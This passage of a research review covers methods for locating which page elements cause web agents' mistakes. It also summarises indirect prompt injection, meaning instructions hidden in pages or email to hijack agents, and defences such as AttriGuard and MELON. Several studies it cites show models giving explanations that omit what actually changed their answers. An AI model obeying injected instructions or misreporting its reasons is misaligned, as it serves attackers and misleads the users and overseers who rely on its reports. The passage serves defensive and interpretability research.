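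The result also depends on the unit of text being deleted. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies ddmin to the short descriptions that an agent uses to choose among skills, which are packaged sets of instructions. It deletes whole clauses and keeps the smallest set that still lets the agent choose correctly. The remaining text is closer to ordinary language than a string of leftover words would be.

### Inputs that a model would never normally see

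The main objection to these experiments is that the reduced inputs, such as the one-word question "did", are not ones people would write. A model's output on such an input may reflect how it handles nonsense rather than how it handled the original question.

One response is to train the model on inputs with parts missing, so that reduced inputs are more like its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several ways of removing words, and uses the model's accuracy on the reduced inputs to measure how out-of-distribution they are. This training made them much less out-of-distribution with every removal method.

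This requires retraining, which outside researchers usually can't do with a commercial model, and it produces a different model from the one they wanted to explain. The retraining also works against the remedy of Feng and colleagues, who train a model to be less certain when too much of the input is missing, because it helps the model answer correctly anyway.

Another response is to fill the gap with something natural. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". An experimenter could insert a word that fits, but the most likely one is the deleted word, "is". Similarly, on the invoice page, a natural name for a blank button next to "Cancel" might well be "Save".

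The same work describes an argument from causal theory against such fillers. Removing a feature should break its connection to the rest of the input, so the filler shouldn't depend on what remains. It is therefore hard to delete information without making the input somewhat unnatural. Replacing the information with different but plausible information is another kind of experiment.

A third response is to reject invalid reduced inputs. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied networks that detect security flaws in C code. They used delta debugging to shorten each program that a network had correctly flagged. Every shortened version had to compile and contain no new flaws. They counted a detection as genuine only if the original flaw was still in the minimal version.

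On one synthetic dataset, this reduced the share of flaws that the three networks detected from 95–100% to 58–63%, and on real code from GitHub, from 55–70% to 46–61%. So the networks flagged many valid programs that no longer contained the flaw. Code that compiles can still be odd (one minimal program has a statement that is only a variable name in parentheses), but it is much closer to a normal input than "did" is.

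Carter and colleagues defend reduced inputs more directly. They argue that if a model relies on patterns that make no sense to people, a faithful method should reveal them, and a method that favours sensible-looking explanations would hide the problem. The output on a reduced input is a fact about the model, but it supports only limited conclusions about the original input.

| Conclusion from a retained fragment | Does it survive the objection? |
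|---|---|
| The model gives this output when it receives only the fragment | Yes, for the masking method used |
| High confidence doesn't show that the model has enough information | Yes |
| The fragment explains the output on the full input | Only with further evidence, such as an edit to the fragment inside the full input |
| The model ignored everything that the search deleted | No |

The last conclusion can fail even when the reduced input is natural. A network might detect a security flaw when it is present, and also raise a false alarm about the surrounding code when the flaw is absent. The minimal program would show only the false alarm. This is another case of overdetermination, because the flaw and the surrounding code could each be enough to trigger a warning.

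### One or two items missing from a long page

A retention experiment on a web agent can also mislead because deleting elements removes the agent's other options. Suppose a search can delete whole elements from the invoice page and ends with a single unnamed button. The agent may still click it because there is nothing else to click. Like "did", the button would preserve the action but contain no reason for it.

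To avoid this, an experimenter could leave every button, link and menu in place and delete only their descriptions. Before the search, they should also run the agent with all the descriptions deleted. If it still takes the same action, the descriptions weren't necessary, and the action may come from the task, the history or the order of the elements.

Such a search would also need to start with large units. On a page with 5,000 items, backward selection would take about 12.5 million runs, because it masks each remaining item in turn before every removal. The search could start with whole regions of the page, much as Zhou and colleagues' method removes sentences before words.

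The objection about unnatural inputs applies much less to minimal failure sets. Most of them contain a single item, so the agent still receives almost the whole page when that item is removed. Missing names and descriptions are also common on real pages. But an element without a tag isn't valid HTML, so the objection applies more to the roughly one in seven WorkArena sets that contain a `select` tag.

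Even a small deletion can make a task impossible. Removing "Broncos", one word of nine, made the question unanswerable. Deleting a button's only name could similarly prevent an agent from completing its task, even on a page with thousands of other items.

In one respect, the objection applies more strongly to minimal failure sets than to retained fragments. A model that keeps its answer on a strange input does so despite the strangeness, but an agent that changes its action after a deletion could be reacting to the strangeness. For example, when the `class` attribute in the incident filter was deleted, the agent may have reacted to a menu that looked unlike its neighbours.

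This doesn't seem to be the usual outcome, since in most of the steps Enomoto and colleagues tested, the agent succeeded at least once with every item on its list missing.

Sets with several items include a partial control, because the agent avoided the recorded mistake when any one item was restored and the others were still missing. The page was still missing nearly as much in those tests, so the gaps alone didn't cause the mistake. A one-item set has no such control, because restoring its only item makes the page normal again. For those sets, replacing the item with something meaningless, like the random class names suggested for the incident filter, would help show whether the mistake came from the missing information or from the odd gap.

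## Experiments that add or change page elements

Some errors are caused by something on the page, such as a look-alike button, a pop-up or a prominent offer. A minimal failure set can't reveal such an item. Suppose a banner can only push the agent towards a mistake. If the agent fails when the banner and some other items are deleted, it will also fail when only the banner is restored, so a 1-minimal set can't include the banner. Successful steps don't reveal these items either, because any that were on the page didn't mislead the agent.

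*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten models that choose where to click, given an instruction and a screenshot. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks landed on another element rather than the background, far more than random clicking would produce. When at least two models got the same example wrong, two or more of them chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. Something about those elements seems to attract models. But these results are observational, so a model might have missed the target even if the element it clicked had been absent.

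### Changing how one item looks

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced VAF, a procedure that changes one item's appearance and counts how often agents click it. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and used the first item on each page as the target. They made 48 versions of the target by editing only the page's CSS, the code that controls appearance, so the wording stayed the same. Four agents saw each version in 50 separate runs, scrolling through screenshots until they clicked an item.

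| Agent | Original click rate | Highest rate, and the change | Lowest rate, and the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9%, larger text | 6.0%, moved to the sidebar |
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | 49.6%, orange background | 5.5%, moved to the sidebar |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0%, item enlarged by half | 6.0%, picture slightly blurred |
| GLM-4.1v-9B | 28.0% | 77.0%, green background | 3.0%, moved to the end of the list |

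A coloured background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that background, size, position and the sharpness of the whole item matter a lot, while fonts, text colour and the sharpness of the picture matter little.

The results for individual agents are less consistent. A green background made GLM-4.1v-9B click far more often, but a purple one cut its click rate to 6%. Larger text had the biggest positive effect on UI-TARS, and a blurred picture had the biggest negative effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of these extremes may be due to chance, since they are the highest and lowest of 48 results. Still, a general finding such as "coloured backgrounds attract agents" poorly predicts what one agent will do on one page.

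Some of the edits also change more than appearance. Blurring the whole item makes its text hard to read, which is close to deleting the text. Moving the item to a sidebar may make it look like an advertisement.

VAF measures preferences among similar items, but appearance seems to matter less when a task has a clear right answer. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) displayed five interface components in sixteen visual themes without changing the markup's meaning. Agents that read the markup completed 99.5% of the tasks, the same as with the browser's standard look. Agents that worked from screenshots completed 92%, compared with 94% with the standard look.

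### Adding icons, pop-ups and delays

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added harmless icons to 885 screenshots on which two models had clicked the right element. They compared icons chosen to fit each screenshot with icons placed at random, and limited how far the chosen ones could overlap the target. The table shows the share of screenshots on which each model missed the target at least once.

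| Model | Random icons | Chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3% | 22% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 33% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 52% |

In the tests with chosen icons, each model had up to 15 attempts per screenshot, and a single miss counted as a failure for that screenshot. The figures therefore overstate how often one edited page would mislead a model.

An agent can miss its target without clicking the added icon. After its first miss on a screenshot, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed in about 58% of later attempts, whether the added icons were chosen or random. But it clicked an added icon in 22.7% of those attempts when the icons were chosen, and in only 0.75% when they were random. Random icons seem to disrupt choices that were already fragile, whereas chosen icons attract clicks. Experiments that add elements should therefore record where the wrong clicks land.

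Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary kinds of interference in *RealGUINoise*. Their benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of noise, including pop-ups, slow loading, tiny close buttons and fake search bars. Seven agents attempted each of their tasks three times on the clean interface and three times on the noisy one. A task counted as completed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

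Every agent did worse with noise. The five web agents completed 13.8% to 42.9% fewer tasks. The best of them, Self-Operating Computer, completed 85.6% of tasks without noise and 71.4% with it.

Allowing three attempts hides part of the drop in success rate. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, those two figures would correspond to success rates of about 48% and 34% per attempt, a relative drop of more than a quarter. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.

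Timing noise reduced completed tasks the most, by 35.3%. The reduction was 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content, 23.1% for altered responses to the agent's actions, and 16.0% for changes in appearance. A delay isn't a page item, so it can't appear in a minimal failure set or a correction set, even when it causes an error.

The noise also changed what agents did when they still succeeded. The number of steps that differed between successful clean and noisy runs averaged 0.81 times the length of the clean run. Two clean runs would differ too, so we would need to compare clean runs with each other to tell how much of the difference the noise caused.

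### True and false information about elements

An experimenter can also leave the screen unchanged and give the agent extra descriptions of its elements. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with five models on phone tasks in *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?*. Accurate descriptions of the key elements raised the models' scores by 12.8 to 29.4 percentage points, averaged over three measures of accuracy. False descriptions lowered scores by only 1.4 to 6.2 points.

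This result doesn't show that the models are hard to mislead. GPT-4o was given the correct action when it picked out the key elements, so the accurate descriptions may have revealed part of the answer. The models also saw a screenshot that contradicted the false descriptions. A fairer comparison would use true and false descriptions of the same element that are equally specific about what to do.

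Removal, replacement and insertion answer different questions, and each has its own weakness:

| Edit | What a changed action shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an item from a correct step | The item helped keep the agent on the right action | Can't find items that mislead the agent |
| Remove an item from a wrong step | The item's presence contributed to the error | The gap can shift the layout or look odd |
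| Replace an item's content | The content made a difference, as well as having something in that place | The new content may have a pull of its own |
| Insert an item | The item can cause an error on this page | Doesn't show that any real error had this cause |

### How to find a correction set

A correction set, the smallest set of items whose removal stops a wrong action, has to come from an error on an intact page. The search takes five steps:

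1. Save the task, the history and the page, and run the step about 20 times to confirm that the same error keeps occurring.
2. List the items that might have caused it.
3. Remove or neutralise all of them together, and check that the error stops.
4. Shrink the list with ddmin, repeating each test.
5. Put the remaining items back and check that the error returns.

The first step assumes that the tester knows which step of the agent's run went wrong, but this is easy to misjudge. Shen, Tang and colleagues (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026) restarted coding agents from different points in failed runs and measured how often they succeeded. AI judges had marked the "first mistake" in each run, but for 66% of these labels, the chance of success didn't drop at the marked step. A tester should therefore check the suspected step by restarting the agent just before and just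 after it.

The candidates could include items near the wrong target, items that share words with the task, and anything that differs from a similar page where the agent succeeds. Running other models on the page may also help, since models often pick the same wrong element.

Deleting an element that the agent wrongly clicked, such as a Cancel button, prevents the click but doesn't show why the agent made it. The tester should instead leave the element in place and change its label, tooltip or colour.

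Neutralising an item is often better than deleting it. If a banner disappears, everything below it moves up, and VAF suggests that position alone can change an agent's choice. Replacing the banner with one of the same size about something irrelevant avoids this problem.

It's also best to judge each test by the agent's action at that one step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* removed the agent's chosen action and let the agent continue. One step later, the original and altered runs had the same next action in only 28.1% of cases. By the end of a task, it would be hard to tell which differences came from the edit.

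### A worked example

In the earlier example, a shopper asked for standard delivery and got express. The banner alone is enough to cause the error, and so are the label "Preferred option" and the default value "Express" together. The tester doesn't know this and has three other candidates: a countdown, some customer reviews and a "Fastest" badge.

The tester decides in advance to count the error as stopped if the agent chooses express in at most 5 of 20 runs. An agent that still made the error half the time would have about a 2% chance of meeting this standard. The counts below are invented.

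| Items neutralised | Express | Standard | Other action | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 3 | 0 | The error repeats |
| All six | 1 | 18 | 1 | The error stops, so the search can start |
| Countdown, reviews, badge | 16 | 4 | 0 | Try the other half |
| Banner, label, default value | 1 | 19 | 0 | Restore the countdown, reviews and badge for good |
| Default value | 17 | 3 | 0 | Try the next chunk |
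| Banner, label | 2 | 17 | 1 | Restore the default value for good |
| Label | 15 | 5 | 0 | The banner has to stay in the set |
| Banner | 16 | 4 | 0 | The label has to stay in the set |
| Banner, label (new runs) | 3 | 16 | 1 | The result holds |
| None (new runs) | 18 | 2 | 0 | The error returns |

The result is {banner, label}. Neutralising either item alone barely helps, which is a sign of overdetermination. The new runs at the end matter because a search tends to keep sets that did well by chance the first time. The last column of counts shows that the agent moved to the right choice rather than to another mistake.

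To look for a second set, the tester can remove the label from the candidate list and search again, which would give {banner, default value}.

The tester can then neutralise everything except the banner. If the agent still chooses express in, say, 16 of 20 runs, every correction set among these candidates must include the banner. The site owner should change the banner and at least one of the other two items.

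The tests in the table used 200 model calls for one error. Enomoto and colleagues used about 45 calls for each WorkArena set they found, so testing errors this carefully would take roughly four times as many calls per set. A tester could reduce the number of calls by using five runs for early tests and 20 only for close results and the final check.

### Existing work on real errors

No published study seems to have run this search on errors that web agents make on their own on ordinary pages. Existing tools mostly look for the step that caused a failure, not the page elements that caused it.

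*ReplayRCA* (2026) asks a model to pick one step in a failed run and suggest a better action. It resets the environment to just before that step, substitutes the action, and measures how often the agent then succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also intervenes on steps and repeats the runs. As a control, it has the agent make the same decision again with nothing changed, which the removal experiments on WorkArena did not do. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several other methods that delete, replace or neutralise single events in a run.

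*CUADebug* (2026) has a model compare the screenshots before and after suspicious steps. This can suggest which page elements the agent's action depended on, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have acted differently without them.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests its explanations by building new tasks that keep the suspected cause and checking whether the same agent makes the same mistake. It explains 1,244 failures across 22 agent setups and ten benchmarks. Repeating the error in a new task makes the explanation more plausible, but a correction set also requires evidence that the error stops when the cause is removed.

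Gao repaired interface components that agents often failed to operate. Correcting the meaning of the markup raised success from 43% to 67%, and making choices and current state visible in the markup raised it to 90%. But each repair changed several things at once, and Gao didn't reduce them to the smallest change that worked. Zhou and colleagues, in a study of mistaken refusals, shrank each prompt to a fragment and then repaired that fragment inside the full prompt. Their method is probably the best model for a study of wrong clicks.

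### Re-running an agent with untrusted content weakened

Security researchers have built tools that do something close to the third step of the search. The tools check whether an agent's action depends on an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction someone hides in a web page or email so that an agent will follow it.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) re-runs the agent each time it proposes a tool call, such as sending a message. The second run has the same task and past actions, but a language model has rewritten the outside content to make it less commanding. The model turns code-like structures into plain sentences, "you should" into a report of what the text states, and claims that an action is necessary into neutral statements. AttriGuard blocks the tool call if the second run doesn't produce an equivalent one.

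He et al. keep the past actions fixed because two runs in which the agent chose its own actions would diverge for unrelated reasons. They use the rewritten content only for checking, because an agent working from it directly could lose details it needs, such as an amount or an address.

None of the standard attacks succeeded against four models protected this way on simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. Attacks tailored to the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% or more for the other defences tested.

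*MELON* (2025) keeps the outside content, replaces the user's task with a neutral one, and checks whether the agent still makes similar tool calls. If it does, the content was enough to cause them. This is a retention test, whereas AttriGuard's is closer to a removal test. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two approaches, using trial runs in which no action takes effect.

Two other tools look for the responsible passage. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives a model the outside content on its own and, if this triggers a tool call, asks the model to delete the segments that caused it. *ActGuard* (2026) divides the content into chunks, looks for those that favour an unexpected action over a more plausible one, and removes only the confirmed injections. The deleted passages resemble a correction set, although neither tool is designed to find the smallest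 one.

These tools would miss many ordinary errors. A look-alike button or a preselected option contains no instructions, so AttriGuard's rewriting might leave its influence intact. Removing all untrusted content wouldn't work either, because the web agent would have no page to act on.

A re-run of this kind could still narrow the search on the delivery page. If the agent stopped choosing express when the text was less commanding, the tester could start with the banner and the label. If it still chose express, it would be better to start with the default value, the layout and the task itself.

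## What agents say they relied on, compared with removal tests

The published minimal failure sets depend on what the agents said they used, because Enomoto and colleagues searched only among the page items the agent had listed as relevant to its action.

If the agent says it relied on an item that had no influence, ddmin will usually put that item back on the page and leave it out of the final set. But ddmin can't add an item that the agent used and didn't name.

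### Steps that succeeded without the listed items

In 81 of the 321 sampled WorkArena steps, or about a quarter, deleting everything on the agent's list of what it relied on made it fail twice. The lists may be mostly wrong, but there are other possible explanations.

Redundancy is one reason an accurate report can disagree with a removal test. If the easygoing agent on the invoice page used only the text "Save" and named only that text, its report would be accurate. But the agent would still click the right button with the text deleted, because other cues also identify the button.

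Another possible explanation is that the agent recovered on a later page, but this can't explain the similar result on WebLINX, which scores single actions. Checking whether the agent's first action changed after the deletion would show how many WorkArena steps involved a recovery.

Requiring the agent to fail twice also hides partial effects. If every deletion made the agent fail half the time, about 80 of the 321 steps would fail twice, almost exactly the number the study found. The lists could therefore have mattered somewhat at nearly every step, or a lot at a few.

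An agent's list of the page elements it relied on may be inaccurate. The agent could name elements that look relevant to the task, whether or not they affected its action. A useful control would be to delete the same number of unlisted elements of the same kinds from the same part of the page. If that caused far fewer failures than deleting the listed elements, the list would contain information about what the agent depends on.

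### A wider list of candidates

Enomoto and colleagues checked the effect of restricting the search to the agent's list by repeating the search with more candidates. They added the five elements whose wording best matched the task, the five whose meaning best matched it, and up to five neighbours of the element the agent had acted on. The wider search produced 83 sets.

They compared how well the two kinds of set predict the ranking of page-shortening methods. With 59 sets of each kind, the correlation with success rates was 0.89 for sets drawn from the self-reported candidates and 0.78 for sets drawn from the wider list. They conclude that restricting candidates to self-reported items doesn't undermine coverage as a measure, and that self-reports are enough to build sets that rank the methods reliably. They suggest that with the wider list, ddmin can select items that the agent didn't report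 and that are less informative for ranking.

The gap may have a simpler cause. The wider search used runs on new versions of the WorkArena tasks, while the figure of 0.89 appears to come from the original sets, built on the same tasks that the success rates came from. Self-reported sets from the new versions are a fairer comparison:

| Candidates | Task versions | Correlation | After adjusting for HTML kept |
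|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Original | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Self-reported | New | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Wider list | New | 0.78 | 0.70 |

On the new versions, the choice of candidates makes little difference.

A ranking test can't show whether the self-reports are complete, though. If every page-shortening method keeps an item, that item doesn't affect their ranking, even if the agent can't act without it. Leaving out an item right next to a listed one would also change the ranking little, because most methods keep or drop the two together. Counting how many of the 83 sets contain an item the agent hadn't listed would be more informative, but the study doesn't report this.

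The self-reported candidates gave 81 sets on the new versions, and the wider list gave only two more. This is weak evidence that agents don't often leave out crucial elements, since deleting the extra elements should otherwise have broken many more steps. But the wider list added at most 15 elements per step, all of them similar to the task or close to the target. It would probably still miss an influential element that was neither, such as a banner at the top of the page.

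### Do models name the factors that matter most?

Completeness is easier to test when the input has few parts, because an experimenter can change each one. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) did this for two workplace decisions that language models might make.

In the first task, a model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisors, using a profile of 18 factors such as age, income and financial goals. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 invented cases. The model also had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it most, and rank them.

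The researchers then calculated two scores for each factor $f$:

$$PN(f) = \frac{\text{runs with } M(x_{-f}) \neq y}{\text{valid runs on } x_{-f}} \qquad PS(f) = \frac{\text{runs with } M(x_{+f}) = y}{\text{valid runs on } x_{+f}}$$

Here $M$ is the model and $y$ is its original output. The input $x_{-f}$ changes only factor $f$, while $x_{+f}$ keeps $f$ and removes the other factors. The researchers ran each altered input three times and excluded invalid responses. The necessity score $PN$ is the share of valid runs in which changing $f$ changed the output, and the sufficiency score $PS$ is the share in which $f$ alone preserved it. On a web page, an element with a high necessity score would be close to a minimal failure set of one element, and one with a high sufficiency score would be close to a sufficient set of one element.

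The study counts eight models, but four of them are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the averages over all eight:

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
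| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models clearly did better than guessing. If a model picked three of 18 factors at random and no scores were tied, at least one unnamed factor would score higher than the weakest named one more than 99% of the time. The second task is easier. If a model picked three of four risky passages at random, the same thing would happen 75% of the time, and if a prompt had only three risky passages, it couldn't happen at all.

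Still, the lists left out important factors. In the advisor task, the strongest unnamed factor had an average necessity score of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the factor that models named first and well above the 0.482 of the one they named third. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the highest of 15 scores, each based on three runs, is probably inflated by chance. Models could also name only three factors, so they had to leave something out when four mattered. The web agents had no such limit in practice, since their candidate sets averaged six or seven items.

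In the prompt task, models most often named attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected their ratings more. They seem to have named what sounded most serious. If web agents do something similar, they would list obvious items such as button labels more often than a `class` attribute or an item's position.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name, at least by the sufficiency measure, but didn't consistently help it put them in order:

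| Reasoning effort | Advisor: stronger factor unnamed (sufficiency) | Prompt: stronger factor unnamed (sufficiency) | Advisor: order matches necessity | Advisor: order matches sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

The named factors also ranked differently by necessity than by sufficiency. In the advisor task, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A list of factors can therefore describe fairly well what was enough for a decision but poorly what would change it. A removal search on web pages tests only what would change the decision.

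### Blank, contrasting and similar values

The necessity score depends on what replaces the original factor. Pawar and colleagues compared three replacement methods on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Blank removal deletes a passage or marks a client's detail as unknown. Contrast substitution uses a very different value, such as the opposite end of the income scale. Similar-value substitution uses a similar one, such as the next income bracket or another passage from the same risk category.

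The table shows the average necessity score of the factor the models named first. The advisor task has two scores for contrasting values because the comparisons used different cases.

| Comparison | Contrasting value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor, against a blank | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| Advisor, against a similar value | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Prompt, against a similar value | 0.706 | 0.311 |

Replacing information with blanks had less effect than replacing it with contrasting values, probably because a model can guess missing information or do without it, whereas a contrasting value leads it to a different output. The web-agent searches only delete items, so they may miss items that would affect an agent's action if their content changed. For example, an agent might still click a button after its "Save" label is deleted, but not after the label is changed to "Delete".

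Replacing a passage with a similar one from the same category also provides a rough control. In the prompt task, this changed the rating about 31% of the time, with nearly the same figure for the factors that models named first, second and third. Some replacements may have differed in severity from the originals. But if much of that 31% reflects sensitivity to any rewording, a good deal of a factor's measured necessity is unrelated to its meaning. The formula doesn't subtract the changes that would occur even if the input stayed the same.

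It would be worth trying three edits on a page item: deletion, a contrasting label, and a synonym. If the first two change the agent's action but the synonym doesn't, the agent probably depends on what the label means.

### What web agents click and what they mention

Yu and colleagues varied the appearance of one item on shopping, travel and news pages and recorded how often the agents' written reasoning mentioned that item. They used another language model to check whether the reasoning named or clearly described the item.

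| Agent and version of the item | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1v-9B, original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| GLM-4.1v-9B, green background | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.1v-9B, moved to the header | 14.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, purple background | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| OpenAI CUA, original | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI CUA, orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% |

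The green background nearly tripled how often GLM clicked the item but barely changed how often GLM mentioned it. If both rates cover the same runs, GLM clicked the green item without mentioning it in at least 37% of them. When the item was in the header, GLM mentioned it almost every time but seldom clicked it.

Yu and colleagues treat a mention of an item as a sign that the agent noticed it. They find that the most-clicked versions generally have higher mention rates for several agents, though GLM is a clear exception. The instructions told agents to begin by describing every item visible on the screen, so a mention often shows only that the agent followed them.

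The measure records whether an agent mentioned a hotel, not whether it gave the colour as a reason. An agent that praised the hotel's reviews and one that praised its green box would count the same. Testing the stated reasons would require finding the runs in which colour changed the agent's choice and counting how often the agent acknowledged it.

### Stated reasons that omit the cause

Researchers have done this kind of test on chat models, mostly with planted hints. They add a suggested answer to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, an accurate explanation should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning models mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models in which the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%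 depending on the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also used hints. In 150 cases where a user's opinion had changed Qwen3.5-397B's verdict on a personal dispute, the model never gave that opinion as the reason. When a hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, it acknowledged the hint 38% of the time.

The researchers' main method looks for causes that nobody planted. An investigating model finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour returns. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Position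 also affects which items web agents click, so an agent could easily give a similarly plausible reason for choosing the first hotel on a page.

In another case, Gemma-3-27B made an error on an intact input, misstating the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Renaming both reduced the error to 1 run in 30, and renaming either one alone stopped it in most runs. In the terms used for web pages, the two names together form a sufficient set for the error, and each name alone is roughly a correction set.

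The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a slightly different input. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

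$\text{Acc}$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved to hit the men.

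Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from the explanations of the models they tested. They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a few labelled features, while Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviours in long, messy conversations. A web page seems closer to those conversations, although a form with a few labelled fields is somewhat like the profiles.

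An agent's written reasoning can affect its action without mentioning what on the page prompted that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes replacing an agent's reasoning partway through with reasoning that favoured another action. The probability of that other action was then 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the action the agent had originally favoured.

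A change of answer does not always show up in a model's reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares runs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning steps stayed highly similar, and usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests aren't suitable for judging self-explanations, partly because both the answer and the explanation can vary between identical runs. This variation is a good reason to distrust a single comparison, but it is much less of a problem for the *Phineas and Ferb* result, which is based on 30 runs of each version.

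### Training models to predict removal tests

If models don't accurately report what influenced them by default, training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of removal tests as training data. They added a random hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, ran Qwen3-8B with and without it, and trained a copy of the model to predict whether the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

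| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

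Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access with a wider range of prompt edits and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. One way to reconcile the results is that a random hint changes a model's answer only if the model wouldn't have given the hinted answer anyway. To predict the change, the model mostly needs to know how it would answer without the hint, which it can find out by answering the question. This gives it an advantage over an outsider even if it doesn't know why it chose the answer.

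Training can also teach a model to cite an obvious cause even when it had no effect. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour in its own words, its explanations cited the user's opinion as an influence in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not. Training on yes-or-no predictions about specific edits worked better and carried over to new kinds of prompt.

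The same approach could work for web agents, with questions such as "Would you still click this button if its `class` attribute were missing?" The experiments on WorkArena and WebLINX tested only 450 steps in total, whereas Li and colleagues describe using tens of thousands of training examples. WebLINX would be the easier source of training examples, since each test there takes one model call. A trained agent could then suggest unlisted items for the search to delete, and deleting them would show whether it was right.

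## Evidence from earlier steps and from inside the model

A minimal failure set covers one page at one step. It can't include the task wording, the agent's earlier actions, or the screenshots, memories of past tasks and written plans that some agents use.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* shows that an agent can easily take an element value from its history instead of from the page. The agent ran on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and received a list of the actions available on the page and up to three of its own earlier steps. For steps with a valid action, the researchers added noise to the model's internal representation of the list. In about half of these steps, the agent had used the same element value before and recovered it from its history. The noise changed the agent's choice only when the list was the only source of the value.

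An item deleted from a WorkArena page could remain in the agent's history in the same way. To check, a tester could delete the item from both the page and the record of earlier steps. The tester would also need to remove it from any screenshots, because a label deleted only from the HTML is still visible in the image.

### Scoring each part of the history

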